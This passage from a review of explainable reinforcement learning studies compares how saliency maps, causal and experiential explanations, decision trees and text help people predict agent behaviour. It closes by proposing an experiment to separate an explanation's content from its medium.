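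Saliency maps on their own gave little or no measurable help with describing the tank, judging Pac-Man agents or identifying Ms. Pac-Man's goal. Each study used a different method to make the maps, so a flaw in any one method can't easily explain all three results. Because the studies differ so much, their agreement is more informative than a difference between their scores.

None of these experiments included value heatmaps or experiential explanations, so they don't show where either would rank. Nobody seems to have compared experiential explanations with reward bars, the most similar method. Showing people both for the same agent would test whether the sentence itself helps or whether any display that names the rewards would work as well.

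## Why some formats help more than others

Unlike the heatmap and the Q averages, the sentences about the blue squares named the danger (content), used words instead of colours or numbers (medium), compared the agent's route with another (contrast), and were easy to interpret (effort). Any of these differences could have produced the better predictions that Alabdulkarim and colleagues found, because their experiments varied more than one at a time. Other studies changed one while keeping another roughly constant, which gives some idea of how much each matters.

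### Naming the danger

For both scored predictions in the simulated room, participants needed to know which shape the agent was avoiding. They could learn this from the experiential explanation but not from the Q averages. The averages showed which route the agent preferred, but participants had already seen that in the correct answer, so the averages added only a rough idea of how strong the preference was.

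The heatmap did show the fact, through the cold colours around the dangerous shapes, but the heatmap group predicted no better than the Q-value group. This is weak evidence because each group had about 20 people, but it suggests that showing a fact through colours people have to interpret may help them little more than leaving it out.

In Crafter, a single value for each forest did not show what Jade would do after collecting the wood. Alabdulkarim and colleagues attribute the better predictions to the additional information in the experiential explanations, and note that people could not use the agent values to predict later actions.

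The same content was even more directly useful in the ordering task. The researchers point out that many people did not rely on the explanation alone, but the most common approach among those people was to use the explanation and add to it, so content alone could still explain why some formats helped more than others.

### Different content in the same medium

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, came closer to isolating the effect of an explanation's content, because they gave competing groups the same format, a sentence with a diagram. Their 120 participants watched an agent play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. During five clips, participants could ask why the agent did or did not take an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next.

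One group received causal explanations. To produce these, a researcher first draws a graph of which quantities in the game affect which others, and through which actions. While the agent trains, the program fits equations that estimate the size of each effect. An explanation follows the chain from an action to the reward but includes only the first and last links, so that a long chain doesn't overwhelm the reader. For example, if someone asks why the agent did not build barracks, the answer is that building supply depots was more desirable, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

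A second group learned only that an action was likely to increase a relevant quantity, such as the number of supply depots, but not what that quantity was for. Another group received more detailed causal explanations, and the last group received no explanations. In the table, "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer, and average scores are shown as percentages.

| Explanation | Correct predictions |
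|---|---|
| Causal | 68% |
| Detailed causal | 63% |
| Relevant quantity | 56% |
| None | 53% |

The causal group did significantly better than the relevant-quantity group (p = 0.035) and the group without explanations (p = 0.005). The relevant-quantity group did about as well as the group without explanations, so a sentence and a diagram are evidently not enough by themselves. The amount of content doesn't explain the results either, because the detailed version did no better than the short one.

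This experiment also depends less on recall than the one in Crafter. Participants had to combine causal chains from different clips for half of the predictions, and they did only slightly worse on these than on the others.

This comparison doesn't isolate content perfectly. The causal method answers a why-not question by contrasting the agent's action with the alternative, which Madumal and colleagues say earlier methods could not do, so some of the benefit may come from the contrast. Causal explanations also include the agent's goal, and this alone might help people predict its next move. An experiment that added the goal to the relevant-quantity explanations would show whether it does.

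Perhaps people judge an explanation's completeness mostly by its content and its understandability mostly by its medium. In the StarCraft study, people rated the causal explanations as significantly more complete, detailed and satisfying than the relevant-quantity ones, but not as significantly easier to understand (p = 0.32). In the simulated room, where the medium also varied, understandability was the clearest advantage of the experiential explanations. The two studies are too different to establish this pattern, and the StarCraft study may have been too small to detect a difference in understandability.

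### The same content in different media

Alabdulkarim and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their sentences only with pictures and numbers. They therefore can't say whether people would have done as well with a picture of the same information.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, tested the effect of format more directly. They took one policy for a simulated car on a three-lane motorway and presented it in four formats: a decision tree, a text generated from the tree, a simplified version of that text, and a short computer program. Each of the 231 participants watched the car drive for a minute. They then predicted what it would do next in four short clips, and repeated the task with one of the explanations.

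People with the tree got the most predictions right. They got about 1.3 more right out of four than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the original text, according to the paper's estimates. The medium can evidently make a large difference even when the content stays the same. But a diagram beat both texts here, which counts against the view that the experiential explanations succeeded because they used words.

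The texts were much longer than an experiential explanation because they described the whole policy. A tree lets the reader follow one branch and ignore the rest, whereas a reader of the text has to find the rule that applies. For a single decision, like the robot's choice at S, there is little to search through, so a sentence may well help as much as a diagram.

The tree's advantage also depended on the reader's experience with computer science. On a score that combined accuracy with confidence, the tree's advantage over the simplified text was 2.52 points, but low experience reduced it by 2.16 points. If low experience was a yes-or-no variable in the model, beginners did about as well with the simplified text as with the tree. This matters more here than the overall result because these explanations are meant for beginners.

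Participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program. Someone who chose a format based on these ratings would therefore choose the one that led to worse predictions, at least for readers with some experience.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues cite the journal version of this study, *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, as preliminary evidence that the exact wording of an explanation may not matter much. The preprint's results are consistent with that, because both texts did worse than the tree by similar amounts. But the small difference between the two texts is not evidence that text and pictures work equally well.

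People don't always prefer words. *Why?* (2021) describes PolicyExplainer, a tool that explains an agent's choices visually. All ten participants preferred its pictures to the text explanations in the study. Four said the pictures were more succinct, and one gave up on the text because it "made no sense". In the simulated room, however, people found the heatmap confusing, so the quality of a particular explanation probably matters more than whether it is a picture or text.

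### What the contrast adds

Contrast alone can't account for the success of the experiential explanations, which explained why the agent didn't act differently. The Q-value display also covered both routes, and in Crafter the agent-value display covered both forests, yet neither led to significantly better predictions than no explanation. Contrast may still have helped once the explanation also named a danger.

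In Narayanan and colleagues' experiment, contrasting a policy with a known one had no significant advantage over describing it in full, even when the contrast was shorter. Forgetting the known policy can't explain this, because 98% of participants correctly applied its rule when tested halfway through.

But those explanations described what the agent did, not why it did it. "Same as the other policy" gives no reason for a move, whereas "the upper route passes the stairs" does. The experiment therefore doesn't test the kind of contrast the onlooker asked for.

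A contrast can also remove the fact that people need. Van der Waa and colleagues simulate the agent's policy and the person's alternative, then translate each into concepts such as "next to a trap" and outcomes such as "reaches the goal". The explanation can then list only what is unique to the agent's policy, or what is unique to either policy, but both versions omit what the two policies share.

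For the robot, suppose the concepts are "next to the stairs", "falls" and "reaches the goal". On the most likely version of the upper route, the robot passes the stairs without falling and reaches the goal. On the lower route, it only reaches the goal. Both comparisons are contrastive, but the first gives an empty explanation because no concept is unique to the agent's choice. The second gives "next to the stairs", which is what the onlooker needs.

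van der Waa and colleagues believe that non-experts mostly want to know the expected consequences of an agent's behaviour and whether the agent finds them good or bad. That seems reasonable, but their survey could not confirm it because all of the sample explanations described consequences. Participants did favour explanations with ample information, which is a reason to be careful about cutting an explanation down to a bare contrast.

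### The work of decoding

Someone who uses a heatmap to predict a move has to compare the colours beside the agent, look for a cold patch, and connect it with an object before they can apply what they have learned to a new map. With an experiential explanation, they can skip most of these steps.

Effort can't be the only cause, however, because the Q averages took very little effort to read. Anyone can see which average is higher. The difficulty comes when readers try to work out what the numbers imply about a different map, because they can't identify an object from two averages. The heatmap may have failed because it was hard to decode, and the Q averages because they left out the information readers needed.

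This is still a guess, since Alabdulkarim and colleagues report neither reading times nor mental effort for each group. The evidence that effort matters comes from Narayanan and colleagues, who excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions twice, even though the task used small decision trees and a simple maze. Researchers who report only on people who pass such a test may greatly overestimate how useful a format would be to the public. Overload may also explain why combined displays sometimes led to worse predictions in the tank experiment.

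The same format can be easy for one person and hard for another. People in the motorway study rated the program as the hardest format to use, and it often confused and discouraged those with little programming experience. One of them said it made them doubt their first choice. People rated text as more useful and easier to use than the program, but the gap was smaller among those with more computer science experience.

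In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability*, Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) also found that some participants had strong preferences that went against the majority, and they argue for explanations that adapt to each person. Their formats differed significantly in how people ranked them and in incorrect compliance, where people go along with a system that is wrong. An adaptive system should probably consider both. If it gave people only the format they liked best, it might give beginners in the motorway study a suitable text but an experienced reader a worse explanation than the tree.

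### Explanations worded by a language model

A language model could make an explanation easier to follow by adapting it to the reader. It might put "regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles" into plainer English, or answer a follow-up question about why blue squares are dangerous. Both Alabdulkarim and colleagues and Madumal and colleagues generated their explanations from templates, so the results above don't show how much readers would benefit from better wording.

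A model that writes explanations freely can also change what they say. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe an earlier method, rationale generation, which trains a model on human explanations to produce what a person might say in the agent's situation. The method uses the agent's state and action but not how the agent chose that action, so its rationales aren't necessarily faithful. A general-purpose language model that is given only a robot's route could likewise produce a plausible but false reason for the route.

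A small edit can make an explanation false. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) uses templates to answer questions about teams of agents that act independently. The order of the tasks is sometimes uncertain, so an answer may be that one task must come first and another "may" need to. If a language model dropped the "may" to make the sentence smoother, the answer would falsely imply that both tasks must come first.

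A fair test of language-model wording would therefore give the model a fixed list of facts, check that its sentences include all of those facts and no others, and compare them with a template that contains the same facts. If the model chose its own facts, an improvement might again come from the content rather than the wording.

### An experiment to separate content from medium

The simulated room would be a good place to test content and medium separately. Six groups could see explanations that differ in only those two respects:

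| Medium | Names the sources of reward | Leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Going up passes the blue squares, which carry a penalty. Going down avoids them. Both lead to the green goal." | "Going up has a lower expected reward. Going down has a higher one. Both figures cover the whole route." |
| Bars | For each route, one bar for the goal and one for the blue squares | For each route, one bar for the total |
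| Map | One map of the value from the goal and one of the penalty from the blue squares | One map of the total value |

Much of this material already exists. Besides the ordinary heatmap, Alabdulkarim and colleagues show separate maps for the influence of the goal and of the blue squares, but did not test these on participants. It would be better to make all six versions from a reward decomposition, because influence predictors can point to a danger that has no effect on the agent's route. The maps should colour only the cells on the two routes. Otherwise they would include information about the rest of the room that the texts and bars lack.

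If the benefit comes from the content, people who learn the sources of reward should predict better in all three media. If it comes from the use of words, people should predict better with either text than with the corresponding bars or maps. Naming the sources might instead help a great deal in text, somewhat in bars and hardly at all in maps. That would suggest that people need the content but can't always find it in the display. Reading times and ratings of mental effort would then show whether the maps were harder to use.

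The texts that leave out the sources should be as long as those that name them, so that the two don't also differ in length. Irrelevant facts could also serve as padding. Boggess and colleagues describe an unfiltered method whose answer to a question about when a drone rescues a victim also mentions an unrelated fire and obstacle. Comparing padded explanations with short ones would show how much irrelevant content makes an explanation less helpful.

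The test questions need to measure more than whether participants remember "avoid blue". Some rooms could have a long safe route and a short one past the squares, so that participants have to judge how much farther the agent will go to stay safe. For other questions, participants could predict which way the agent would go if someone removed the squares. A follow-up experiment could also test the effect of contrast by showing half of the participants only the agent's own route.

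About 25 people in each of the six groups, or 150 in total, would be enough to detect an average benefit of 19 percentage points from content, because all three media contribute to the comparison. Detecting a benefit that is 19 points larger in one medium than in another would take about 150 people per group, or 900 in total. The larger version would cost about $3,400 before the recruitment website's fees, if each participant were paid $3.75, as in Alabdulkarim and colleagues' first experiment.
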